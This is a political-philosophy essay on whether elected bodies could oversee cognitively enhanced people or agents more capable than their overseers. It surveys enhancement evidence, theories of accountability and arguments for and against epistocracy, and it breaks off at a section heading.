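# Democratic oversight of enhanced people and of agents more capable than their overseers

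## What would be overseen, and what oversight requires

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, devices or genetic techniques to make people more able. Applied ethicists have debated it for more than two decades, mostly over whether it is safe, fair or permissible. A narrower question in political philosophy is whether, if some people came to think much better than the rest, elected bodies could still decide what those people do with public money and power, and hold them to account when things go wrong. Artificial agents that outperform everyone raise the same question, and public bodies have already begun to face it in their case.

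Democracies have long dealt with a mild version of this problem, since legislators supervise central banks, armies and safety regulators whose staff know far more than they do. Legislators manage because they can find out, with some help, whether the work is any good. Enhancement would matter to government chiefly if it took that ability away, but current enhancements do not make anyone much more capable.

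### Cognitive and moral enhancement

Cognitive enhancement here means an intervention that raises memory, reasoning or other mental abilities above what the person would otherwise have. Much of the literature defines it more narrowly. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, reserve the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that take a capacity beyond normal, and the definition quoted in *Pills or Push-Ups?* likewise covers only improvement beyond good health. Both definitions require distinguishing enhancement from treatment.

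*Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) gives six reasons to doubt that anyone can usefully draw a line between therapy and enhancement. One concerns abilities that vary along a bell curve. If a woman's natural ability is two standard deviations above average and a neurological disease reduces it by one, curing her counts as therapy even though she is still well above average. A man who starts two standard deviations below average and gains one counts as enhanced, though he remains less able than most people. An overseer has little use for the distinction, because she needs to know how able the person is now and whether anyone can still check the person's work.

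Bostrom and Roache also ask how "internal" an intervention has to be to count as an enhancement. Glasses, software that enlarges text and a personal assistant all help people do more, so without some condition of this kind every tool would count. One definition, quoted in *The Psychonauts' World of Cognitive Enhancers*, does include external information processing. The condition matters for oversight because a council can buy the same software as the people it supervises, or take theirs away, but can't do either with a genome.

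Moral enhancement means an intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives or judgement. Darby and Pascual-Leone recall an early proponent, Delgado, who experimented with brain stimulation and wanted biomedical as well as educational means of reducing violence because destructive technology was advancing while morals were not. Moral enhancement is relevant here as a possible substitute for oversight, since capable people might need less watching if a treatment made them reliably good.

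### What the techniques can do now

Researchers usually report an enhancer's effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the treated and untreated averages divided by the standard deviation. On an IQ test, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 would equal about 3 points, though most of the tasks used are not IQ tests.

Stimulant drugs are the route with the longest record. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of healthy, rested adults. They found an overall effect of 0.12 for modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, 0.21 for methylphenidate (Ritalin), and none for d-amphetamine. Methylphenidate had its largest effect on recall, at 0.43. These gains may not carry over from laboratory tasks to anything else. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025),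 in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and sit an exam on them the next day. Some took the drug before studying, some before the exam, and some took only a placebo. Exam results did not differ between the groups. But groups of about 25 are too small to reveal an effect of 0.2, so the trial is evidence only against a large benefit.

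*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports a stranger result. Forty people took three stimulants and a placebo in separate sessions and worked on the knapsack problem, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and moved more items in and out, but chose slightly less valuable sets. Those whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to make worse than average moves on a drug. This is discouraging because anyone choosing people for demanding research would choose strong performers, but forty people and one kind of puzzle are thin evidence.

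Brain stimulation does about as well as the drugs. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials that compared real with sham stimulation during the same mental training. The real current added 0.19 to working memory. On tasks that participants had not practised, the gain was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Implanted brain interfaces are more ambitious, but their developers have mainly aimed to restore lost movement and speech, not to make healthy people cleverer.

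Embryo selection attracts the boldest claims. Fertility treatment often produces several embryos, and polygenic screening helps parents choose among them by adding up many small genetic associations into a score for each. American companies already sell predictions of intelligence based on these scores (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*; Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). In September 2026 one of them, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a model worth 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring of ten embryos. Compared with an average embryo, the expected gain from choosing the best-scoring one is about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated these gains at about 3 and 2.5 points.

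Choosing from more embryos would not help much. If scores among sibling embryos follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the family mean, and the best of twenty averages 1.87. The company's figures imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so going from ten embryos to twenty would add about a point and a half. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports a gain of 6 points from ten embryos in a separate simulation of 100,000 families. For comparison, one person's scores on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

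Even these gains are in dispute. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability when tested on siblings. The American advertising industry's watchdog nonetheless recommended that the company stop implying it can identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. Such scores work less well among relatives than in the general population, according to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, and nobody has fully tested them in embryos. Any benefit would also take years to arrive, because a child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will not reach adulthood until about 2045.

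Gene editing would let parents give a child variants that neither of them carries. But a large effect on intelligence would require changing many genes at once, and SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* quotes Anomaly, of the screening company Herasight, as saying that this "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo screening, a rival technique, so the forecast calls for some caution. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* gives a rough idea of what a much larger genetic change might do. People three standard deviations above the mean on a genetic score for general ability, roughly one person in 740, were ahead by one to two standard deviations in cognitive and educational outcomes. That would be 15 to 30 points on an IQ scale, and legislators already deal with people that far above the average.

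On moral enhancement, Darby and Pascual-Leone found 48 studies that applied brain stimulation to morally relevant behaviour, with mixed effects. In one experiment, stimulating the right prefrontal cortex made people share more money when the other player could punish a stingy offer, but less when he could not. This looks like closer attention to what others expect rather than greater kindness. Darby and Pascual-Leone conclude that stimulation can alter moral behaviour but is unlikely to improve it in every situation. They also warn that journals' preference for positive findings probably makes the published results look better than they are. No existing treatment could replace supervision.

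Large enhancement is therefore still hypothetical. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* fairly criticizes part of the debate for fixating on superhuman intelligence when the actual drugs do so little. But the hypothetical is useful because it isolates how much of oversight depends on overseers being roughly as clever as the people they oversee, which ordinary expertise leaves unclear.

### Access, direction and account

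"Controlling" enhanced people can mean three things. Regulating access means deciding who may undergo an enhancement, who may provide it and on what conditions. Directing means telling enhanced people which problems to work on, setting limits and ordering them to stop. Holding to account means requiring them to explain afterwards what they did, for which they may be penalized.

A state could license enhancement strictly and then ignore what its recipients do, or it could leave access to the market and closely supervise the people who use it. At present, even the market gets little supervision. Live Science (2026) notes that embryo selection has no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use, and that companies are under little obligation to disclose the studies behind their products. The laws on embryo selection and editing are covered later in this report.

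A difference in ability also affects each job differently. Regulators of access judge a pill or a test, and ordinary trials can measure its effects before anyone has become more capable than the overseers. Directing is harder, because an overseer can name a goal without understanding whether a plan would serve it. To hold someone accountable, an overseer has to understand what has already happened, which is sometimes easier than judging a plan because there are results to examine.

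Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), limits accountability to retrospective scrutiny. He classifies consultation and participation separately because they contribute to a decision before it is made. He concedes that the line can be thin in practice. Officials who expect a hearing behave differently beforehand, so holding them to account afterwards partly directs what they do.

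### Principals, agents and accountability

In economics and political science, a principal is the party that delegates a task, and an agent is the party that carries it out and usually knows more about it. For example, a patient delegates to a surgeon, and a legislature delegates to a central bank. The agent may have aims of its own, and the principal sees only part of what it does. In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that delegation to expert bodies works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the task back. He considers a hypothetical artificial agent with governing powers, and fears that it would understand the principal far better than the principal understands it.

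Accountability overlaps with oversight but is not identical to it. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This requires the forum to be able to see the conduct. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it a hearing is only an exchange of information. He also insists that openness alone is not accountability. For example, a laboratory can publish all its records without anyone having the job of reading them.

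A forum can hold someone to account without being their principal. Courts do this with officials they did not appoint, and professional associations do it with their members. A forum can also leave sanctions to another body. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Sanctions need not be legal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, faced two courts, and Bovens counts the ruin of her public image among the consequences.

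Accountability concerns how agents have behaved, while the political philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with what they could do. According to Rost, Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master, who suffers little interference but is still unfree. On this view, even if enhanced people behaved well, citizens would need effective ways to contest and control what enhanced people do. The standard also applies to the overseers, since a body with unchecked power over enhanced people would dominate them.

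### Bounded and radical gaps

The capability gap is how far the overseen surpass their overseers. It is bounded if the overseers can still judge the work themselves, with advisers if necessary, and radical if they cannot. The distinction comes from Rost, who treats it as a matter of degree with no sharp threshold.

Rost uses central banks as his example of accountability across a bounded gap. Legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, follow the bank's testimony well enough to challenge it, and replace its leadership through appointments. These checks are independent of one another, so a bank that explains itself badly can still lose its governor. Rost argues that under a radical gap the checks fail together, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate the work. Published data don't help overseers who cannot interpret them. An explanation may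 persuade them without informing them, and if they dismiss someone, they cannot be sure that the person was at fault.

Secrecy is a different and milder problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered software that predicts reoffending, whose developer kept its workings as a trade secret. The software was a simple statistical model that a competent statistician could have followed if the developer had disclosed it. Disclosure would not help with reasoning that no one on the overseers' side could follow, however long they had.

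Under Rost's definition, a gap is radical only once the overseers can no longer judge the work, so oversight fails there almost by definition. The open question is which real differences in ability would qualify. None of the gains measured so far comes close. A gain of seven IQ points is less than the spread within an ordinary committee. The gap also depends on the task and on who advises the overseers, so the same council overseeing the same people might face a bounded gap in engineering and a radical one in mathematics.

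### An invented council

In an invented example, a country of one million citizens elects a council of 15, which supervises 200 cognitively enhanced researchers in public laboratories. The councillors are all unenhanced at first. If they shared the work evenly, each would have to keep up with about 13 researchers.

The citizens are the council's principal, and the council is the researchers' principal, so oversight can fail in either relationship. The council regulates access when it decides who may join the 200. It directs research when it tells the laboratories to work on crop disease or to abandon a line of research. It holds a team to account if a batch of treated seed makes people ill and it summons the team, hears its explanation and closes its laboratory.

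Suppose the team had claimed beforehand that the seed treatment was safe. If the gap is bounded, with the researchers about as far ahead of the councillors as leading specialists are today, the council can hire outside toxicologists to repeat the tests and check the team's argument. If the gap is radical, no outsider can follow the argument. The council can still refuse permission, stop the salaries, or count the sick afterwards, but it cannot tell before the planting season whether the claim is true.

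## Whether greater ability gives a claim to rule

In the invented country, 15 unenhanced councillors give orders to 200 people who think better than they do. Some philosophers would say that the 200 should be running the council instead. If they are right, democratic oversight of enhanced people would be a mistake even where it was possible.

Epistocracy means rule by those who know more, or extra political power for them. The word comes from Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), an essay that argues against the idea. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) gives the usual argument for it:

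1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. Those who know the answers should rule.
4. Therefore, the elite should rule.

Democrats have often denied one of the first two premises, claiming that politics is a matter of preference or that political knowledge is spread evenly. A large enhancement would make it harder to claim that knowledge is spread evenly, so whether the argument succeeds depends largely on the third premise.

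### Guardians, extra votes and exams

In Plato's *Republic*, a small class of guardians holds all political power after decades of training in mathematics and philosophy. They own no property and have no private families, so they have little to gain from office.

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted nearly everyone to vote but some people to vote more than once. His argument starts with two people who disagree about a business they share, so that one has to give way. Mill thought it more unjust for the person with better judgement to do so. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought large groups could be compared with rough accuracy. He would have given two or more votes to graduates, members of the professions, bankers and manufacturers, among others. He thought the rules might require three years in an occupation first,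 so that nobody took it up just for the extra votes. He refused to give extra votes for wealth, and insisted that even the poorest citizen should be able to earn them by passing an exam.

Mill had two reasons for supporting plural voting, which would give educated people extra votes. Manual labourers were the largest class, and he feared they would pass laws purely in their own interest. He also thought it harmful for a constitution to treat ignorance as entitled to as much power as knowledge. The second reason would still apply after schools improved, and *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues, against many interpreters, that Mill meant plural voting to be permanent.

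Jason Brennan, a leading contemporary defender of epistocracy, compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a serious complaint if the jurors who convicted him ignored the evidence or couldn't follow it. Voters also make important decisions that the state enforces on other people, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan only asks uninformed and irrational voters to stay at home in his book on voting, but later argues for barring them, which could be done with an exam in basic political knowledge.

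Brennan's argument gives enhanced people only limited support because it sets a minimum level of competence. A brilliant juror, for example, doesn't get a second vote. If ordinary citizens can pass the exam, the 200 enhanced people gain nothing unless someone raises the pass mark. The next section discusses that possibility and Daniel Wikler's related work on competence thresholds. Mill's argument compares people with one another, so it would favour the 200 immediately.

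### The morally enhanced

All three proposals reward knowledge, but a knowledgeable person may still be selfish. Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, asks what would follow if a treatment made people reliably more moral. He assumes that a state would have to treat everyone, since potential terrorists are unlikely to volunteer. Bodies respond differently, so some people would improve much more than others. Scientists able to produce the improvement could presumably also measure it, and officials could then identify the citizens who were consistently more moral than the rest. Sparrow thinks these citizens would have a prima facie claim to over-representation, one that holds unless something outweighs it.

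Sparrow tests this claim against three theories of what democracy is for. On elite theories, democracy is a competition between small groups for the public's votes, so little would be lost if only the morally enhanced could stand for office, since voters could still vote them out. On epistemic theories, democracy is valuable because majorities tend to reach correct decisions, and the morally enhanced would presumably be right more often about what policy should aim at. Deliberative theories value government by reasons that have survived public debate, so people who were better at telling good moral arguments from bad, and less swayed by self-interest, might deserve extra weight. Sparrow thinks the case is strongest on elite theories. He offers the argument as a reason for egalitarians to distrust moral enhancement, and doesn't recommend giving the enhanced more power.

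In a reply, *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement on Political Privileges and Fair Equality*, Ram-Tiktin (2014) points out that people already differ in moral capacity. A judge is presumably a better person than a convicted rapist, but she has no greater civil rights, and her authority to imprison him comes from her office. Ram-Tiktin concludes that political equality never depended on equal ability.

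The example is less helpful than it looks, because many places take the vote away from convicted criminals. Sparrow mentions this practice and suggests that it may be justified partly because criminals have shown themselves untrustworthy. Comparing a saint with an ordinary law-abiding citizen would serve Ram-Tiktin better, since no democracy gives the saint a second vote.

She also argues that truly moral people would refuse political privileges, because accepting them would violate the equal worth of persons. But this assumes that the privileges are wrong, which is the point in dispute. If over-representation would make government more just, moral people would have a duty to accept it. Sparrow notes that Plato expected his guardians to rule reluctantly and out of duty.

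Sparrow's more practical worry is that the treatment might fail without anyone noticing. Astronomers saw canals on Mars for years because they expected to see them, and a false claim to have made someone more moral would be even harder to refute because people disagree about who is moral. Authoritarian rulers already like to claim moral superiority. Since no existing treatment reliably improves anyone's conduct, an unnoticed failure is currently the more realistic danger.

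### Expertise and authority

The main objections to epistocracy are arguments that greater ability does not entitle anyone to rule. Most were written with human rulers in mind, so each should be tested against the case of an agent that really did know better and could not be corrupted.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what government should do. He denies that this puts them in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. His argument runs roughly as follows:

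1. Political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable citizen.
2. For any supposedly wiser group, some reasonable citizens could doubt that it would govern better.
3. Therefore, the group's wisdom cannot justify giving it more power, even if the wisdom is real.

The first premise is a version of public reason, the requirement that political power rest on reasons citizens can follow and could accept. Estlund counts only the objections of reasonable citizens. This excludes someone who thinks his own race should rule, but a reasonable citizen's objection can count even if it is mistaken. For example, even if the pope does know God's will, an atheist can reasonably doubt that he does.

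The second premise needs more defence, because it seems unreasonable to deny that education helps people govern well. Estlund accepts that a better educated population would tend to rule more wisely, but it doesn't follow that its educated members would rule more wisely than the rest, because they may share other traits that cancel the benefit. Suppose people who seek education are more racist than average, and remain so after they receive it. One could correct for this by giving extra votes only to a representative sample of the educated, balanced by race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain a bias that nobody has measured or even thought of. He thinks it is reasonable to suspect one, given the history of privileged groups.

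The same reasoning applies to enhancement. A country might be governed better if everyone were enhanced, but worse if it gave extra power to an enhanced few. Those few might be mostly rich or unusually ambitious, or the treatment might have side effects on their character. Correcting the sample would also be harder, since 200 people may include hardly anyone from some parts of society.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong because the procedure tends to get things right. His defence doesn't rely on numbers, or on fairness alone, since a coin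 toss would also be fair. He therefore needs reasonable people to agree that democracy makes better decisions than a coin toss, but to disagree about whether experts make better decisions than democracy. That distinction is hard to draw, and he admits that he has no general account of which doubts are reasonable.

Brennan's reply is more damaging. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from exercising power over others, so he doesn't need to show that knowledge gives anyone authority. Citizens who fail his exam might reasonably doubt that it is fair, so Estlund's second premise has some force here too. But Brennan can ask why the state must justify taking power from incompetent citizens when it never justified giving them that power.

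Estlund's argument already assumes that some know better than others how to rule, so the existence of a superior agent wouldn't refute it. Proof of the agent's superiority would weaken the argument if no reasonable person could doubt that proof. An agent might build up a public record of correct forecasts about harvests or inflation, but these wouldn't establish that its aims were good. Under a radical capability gap, where nobody else can judge the agent's work, citizens would have even more reason to doubt.

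### Dahl's case against guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" for any system in which an elite has final authority because of its superior knowledge and virtue. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, makes an argument that can be set out like this:

1. A group should have complete and final authority only if its members are clearly better than others at judging both what government should aim at and how to achieve it, will reliably serve the public good, and can lose power if they abuse it.
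2. No group of adults meets these conditions.
3. Therefore, no group of adults should have complete and final authority.

On knowledge, Dahl argues that most policies involve trade-offs that evidence alone cannot settle. Preserving a wilderness may cost miners their jobs, and science cannot determine how many jobs a wilderness is worth. On virtue, he cites Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and similar views from delegates to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Guardianship also raises practical problems, since somebody has to choose the first guardians. If those guardians choose their successors, an aristocracy of talent may become one of birth, and if they don't, it is unclear who should.

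Dahl also points out that governments badly neglected the interests of groups without a vote, such as women, slaves and manual workers. He quotes Mill, who asked whether Parliament ever looked at a question from a working man's point of view. Mill used this point to argue for giving everyone a vote, and saw no conflict between that and giving some people several votes.

Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. This is surely true, but Dahl can accept it, because he denies only that anyone is *so definitely* better as to deserve final authority. A more serious limitation of Dahl's argument is that it applies only to complete authority. It is an objection to Plato, but hardly to Mill's proposal to give some people extra votes, since everyone else keeps a vote and those with extra votes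 never have the final say.

A superior agent would weaken Dahl's argument most, because his second premise is about adults and his evidence is about people. An artificial agent might have no children to favour and no desire for wealth. It might also predict the effects of policies so well that disagreement about means would largely disappear. Disagreement about ends would remain if there is no fact about how to weigh jobs against wilderness, but if there is such a fact, the agent might know it. But removing a bad ruler would become harder, because citizens would need a way to discover that they should dismiss a ruler that could outthink them, and a way to do it.

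### Equal standing

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano offers an argument that depends much less on the rulers' faults. He holds that justice requires institutions to treat people as equals publicly, in a way that ordinary citizens can see for themselves. His argument, published in full in 2008, can be put in four steps:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally.
2. People disagree about what treating interests equally involves, and everyone's judgement is fallible and leans towards their own experience and concerns.
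3. In these conditions, citizens can see that they are treated as equals only if each has an equal say in settling the disagreement.
4. Therefore, each citizen should have an equal say.

A citizen whose vote counts for less because an official has judged her reasoning inferior may sincerely disagree with that judgement. She has no way to confirm that the people with more votes are considering her interests properly, or to tell whether their claim to know better is true.

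An epistocrat could respond that people can also see results. If enhanced rulers gave everyone excellent schools and hospitals, citizens might feel more equal than they do under a democracy that neglects them. Christiano answers that people would still disagree about whether the benefits were fairly shared. That seems right in close cases but less convincing when the benefits are large. A citizen who had watched infant mortality fall by half might reasonably care more about that than about her share of the vote.

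Equal say also has to be compatible with officials having more power than other citizens. Christiano would have citizens choose the aims of policy and leave the means largely to officials and experts. This suits the invented council, which sets the researchers' goals without running their experiments. It works less well when the choice of means changes the goal without anyone noticing.

This argument would still hold for a superior agent because it depends on what citizens can see, and they would be no better at checking the agent's motives than they are now. The only difference would be that citizens give up more to keep an equal say, because the agent would govern better.

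*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail against rule by an artificial intelligence that decides better than any humans, alone or together. It objects instead that such rule would deny a people, as a collective, adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country that abolishes slavery after a long public struggle has achieved something that it would not have achieved if a benevolent ruler had done it for them. This objection applies even if the ruler never makes a mistake. But the people who suffer during such a struggle might reasonably prefer the ruler.

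### Whether many heads beat the best ones

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues that democracy can be wiser than rule by experts. Her argument relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, according to which a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can beat a group made up of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. The theorem has several conditions:

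1. The problem is hard enough that nobody always finds the best solution alone.
2. Everyone is competent enough to get stuck at only a limited number of wrong answers.
3. For every answer except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
4. The pool is large, and so is the group drawn from it.

Landemore infers that including everyone is usually the best way to get good decisions, because it brings in more ways of thinking. The inference depends on political problems resembling those in the theorem, where everyone recognises an improvement on sight. In politics, people often disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement.

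A second result is that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose the right dose of a seed treatment is 100 grams and three councillors guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average squared error is 375 and the variance is 350, so the squared error of their average guess is 25. That guess, 105, is off by 5, while the best councillor's guess is off by 10.

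If an enhanced researcher joins them and guesses 101, the average of all four guesses is 104, which is worse than her guess alone. Diversity helped the councillors because each was badly wrong in a different way, and someone who is hardly ever wrong has little to gain from it. The theorem has the same weakness, since its first condition fails if someone always finds the best solution. Estlund notes that Aristotle also thought many people could judge better than a few, but made an exception for a person so much wiser that consulting others would only do harm. Aristotle thought such a person ought to rule.

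Large numbers can make up for low ability, but only if people judge independently. If a million citizens each had an independent 51% chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority would almost certainly be right. But Sparrow points out that citizens rely on a limited range of media. If each citizen followed one of 101 equally popular news outlets, and each outlet was independently right 51% of the time, the majority would be right only about 58% of the time, less often than one enhanced person who was right 60% of the time.

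Even when diversity helps, it is a reason to hear everyone but not yet to give everyone an equal vote. As Estlund observes, a wise elite could listen to a public debate and then vote among themselves. Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, defends theories like Landemore's against the charge that they rest the case for democracy on a gamble. The gamble would probably fail if a superior agent existed.

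### Votes, office, advice and agendas

Extra votes are an odd way to empower a tiny minority, because they would usually be either negligible or decisive. Suppose that all one million citizens can vote. With two votes each, the 200 enhanced citizens would cast 0.04% of the total. With 100 votes each, they would cast about 2%, which could swing a close election if they all voted the same way but would otherwise make no difference. To match the other 999,800 citizens, they would need 4,999 votes each.

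Mill would allow some people extra votes only if they could never outweigh everybody else. He was thinking of a large educated class, for whom a few extra votes each would be plenty. If only 200 people had extra votes, the same limit would allow each of them thousands. But Mill also thought that anyone with complete power stops listening, and that the healthiest position is to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". This counts against giving the enhanced anything close to a majority of votes.

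Enhanced people are more likely to gain power by winning office than through a change in the voting rules. Eight enhanced councillors would hold a majority on a council of 15. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that well-designed representative democracies already help a particularly competent subset of citizens to rule, while avoiding the usual objections to epistocracy. No official has to rank the citizens, and anyone who suspects enhanced candidates of bias can vote against them. But equal votes don't guarantee equal chances of winning office. Ram-Tiktin considers these unequal chances the real danger of moral enhancement, because a treatment that worked best on people who were already able would shut others out of positions that require good moral judgement.

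Enhanced people could also gain power as advisers. Dahl repeats the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and compares them to a physician whose recommendations a patient may refuse. He concedes that reliance on experts poses a serious problem for political equality, and then sets it aside. A council that keeps the final say has less control if one adviser decides which options it sees, or even the order in which it votes on them.

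Suppose the council can fund research into crops, dementia or batteries, and has three factions of five members each. From most to least preferred, the first faction ranks them crops, dementia, batteries; the second ranks them dementia, batteries, crops; and the third ranks them batteries, crops, dementia. Crops would then beat dementia, dementia would beat batteries, and batteries would beat crops, each by ten votes to five. An adviser who wants crops to win can schedule dementia against batteries first, then the winner, dementia, against crops. If she wants batteries, she can start with crops against dementia. As long as the councillors vote for what they prefer, she can get any result she likes, even though she has no vote herself. If one project would beat both of the others, the order makes no difference, but she can still leave that project off the list.

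## Whether the unenhanced would keep equal rights

Ordinary citizens cannot oversee anyone if they have lost the right to vote, hold office or run their own lives. The unenhanced people of the invented country have so far kept all these rights. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that an enhanced majority could be entitled to take some liberties away from the unenhanced, for the same reasons that states now give for restricting the liberties of people with intellectual disabilities.

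### Wikler's moving threshold

Wikler made the argument in a chapter of *Human Enhancement*. The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor, quotes its main passages in *Future Incompetence* (2009). Wikler starts with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. On certain farms, such people don't seem slow, even to themselves. When they move to a city, their minds are the same as before, but they can no longer cope, because a more able majority has arranged life there to suit itself. A humane state then supervises them, leaving them as much choice as it safely can but removing rights where they would otherwise come to serious or irreversible harm.

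The argument can be set out like this:

1. A society may restrict the liberty of people who cannot manage their own affairs without serious harm, as far as their protection requires.
2. Whether people can manage depends on how demanding their surroundings are, as well as on their abilities.
3. A majority may make those surroundings more demanding to suit itself, even if some people then cannot manage.
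4. An enhanced majority could build a society in which unenhanced people cannot manage.
5. Therefore, an enhanced majority could be justified in restricting unenhanced people for their own good.

Wikler asks whether people "engineered to be born smart" would be within their rights to restrict the rights of unenhanced people, and answers yes. He also asks whether unenhanced people would have reason to distrust these self-appointed guardians, or would object only because they would be the ones restricted. Hanson argues that paternalists who would rule the lives of less able people today, for those people's own good, should be willing to let enhanced people do the same to them.

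Suppose 900,000 of a country's million citizens are enhanced. This majority replaces the state pension with investment accounts that savers have to adjust every week. Enhanced savers do the calculations in their heads and retire richer than before. Unenhanced savers make mistakes, and many are broke by 60, so the government appoints trustees to run their accounts. A man who managed his money well at 40 has a trustee at 50, even though he is just as clever as he was then.

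The number of people affected would depend on the size of the enhancement. Suppose life becomes unmanageable for anyone more than two standard deviations below a society's average IQ. With an average of 100, the cut-off is 70, and about 2% of people fall below it. If nearly everyone else gained 7 points, roughly what Nucleus claims for embryo selection, the cut-off would rise to 77, and about 6% of the unenhanced would fall below it. A gain of 30 points would put half of them below the cut-off, and a gain of about 60 would put nearly all of them below it. No court decides competence by IQ alone, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that a modest enhancement would put some more people below the cut-off without making the unenhanced incompetent as a class.

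Disability rights campaigners would reject the first premise. Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must help them exercise it. On that approach, the unenhanced saver should get an adviser instead of a trustee. This works as long as he understands the advice well enough to refuse it. Otherwise, the adviser is in effect making his decisions for him, as a trustee would.

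The third premise is the weakest, because a right to self-determination could forbid some arrangements that disadvantage less talented people without forbidding all of them. Wikler supports the premise by pointing out, correctly, that nobody assumes a right strong enough to forbid them all, since such a right would probably forbid cities. But building codes allow stairs and often require a ramp as well, and a similar rule could make the enhanced keep a simple pension scheme alongside the complicated one. Whether such a rule is reasonable depends largely on how much people would lose by it. A second pension scheme costs little, but it would be much harder to insist on keeping the old hospitals if the enhanced had built new ones that saved many more lives but that no unenhanced patient could navigate.

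### A classical liberal reply

Classical liberalism gives competent adults a wide area of life in which the state may not interfere, even for their own good. In *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), Gentzel argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people paternalistically, but doesn't let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability.

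Being less able than others is arguably not enough to forfeit liberty. A financial adviser understands investment better than her clients, but she has no right to seize their savings to protect them from bad choices. Her clients are relatively incompetent, meaning that they invest less well than she does. A person is absolutely incompetent if he can't do something well enough to avoid serious harm, however well others do it.

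In Wikler's farm example, the worker was always less able than most people, but this did him no harm until the majority built a city around its own abilities. His relative incompetence then became absolute. If the unenhanced saver really can't avoid ruin, he is likewise incompetent by a test that many classical liberals accept, and Gentzel's own principle would allow the government to appoint a trustee for him. To avoid this conclusion, Gentzel needs a standard of competence that doesn't change with the surroundings.

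Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers two standards for who should have liberty, and only one depends on a person's surroundings. Mill says that people who still need others to take care of them must be protected against their own actions, and whether someone needs care plainly depends on where they live. He also says that the principle of liberty applies once people can be improved by free and equal discussion. Unenhanced adults could meet this second standard anywhere, at least among themselves. But how well a fixed standard protects people depends on who applies it, and Mill used this one to excuse despotism over peoples he called barbarians.

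A fixed standard also has a drawback, because it leaves the saver free to ruin himself. Many liberals would accept this, since people are already free to gamble away a house. It is harder to accept if the mistakes are frequent and fatal, and more care could not have prevented them.

Another reply is that the enhanced created the danger and can't use it as their excuse. A landlord who rips out the lift should not confine a tenant in a wheelchair to her flat because the stairs are dangerous. This seems right in cases such as the pension, where the enhanced could easily have kept the old scheme. But the reply is awkward for a classical liberal to give, because the enhanced may have made their surroundings more demanding just by signing complicated contracts with one another, and a state that stopped them would be interfering with competent adults. Laws that require reasonable accommodation for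 disabled people would protect the unenhanced better here, but classical liberals have often been wary of such laws.

### Why the argument needs an enhanced majority

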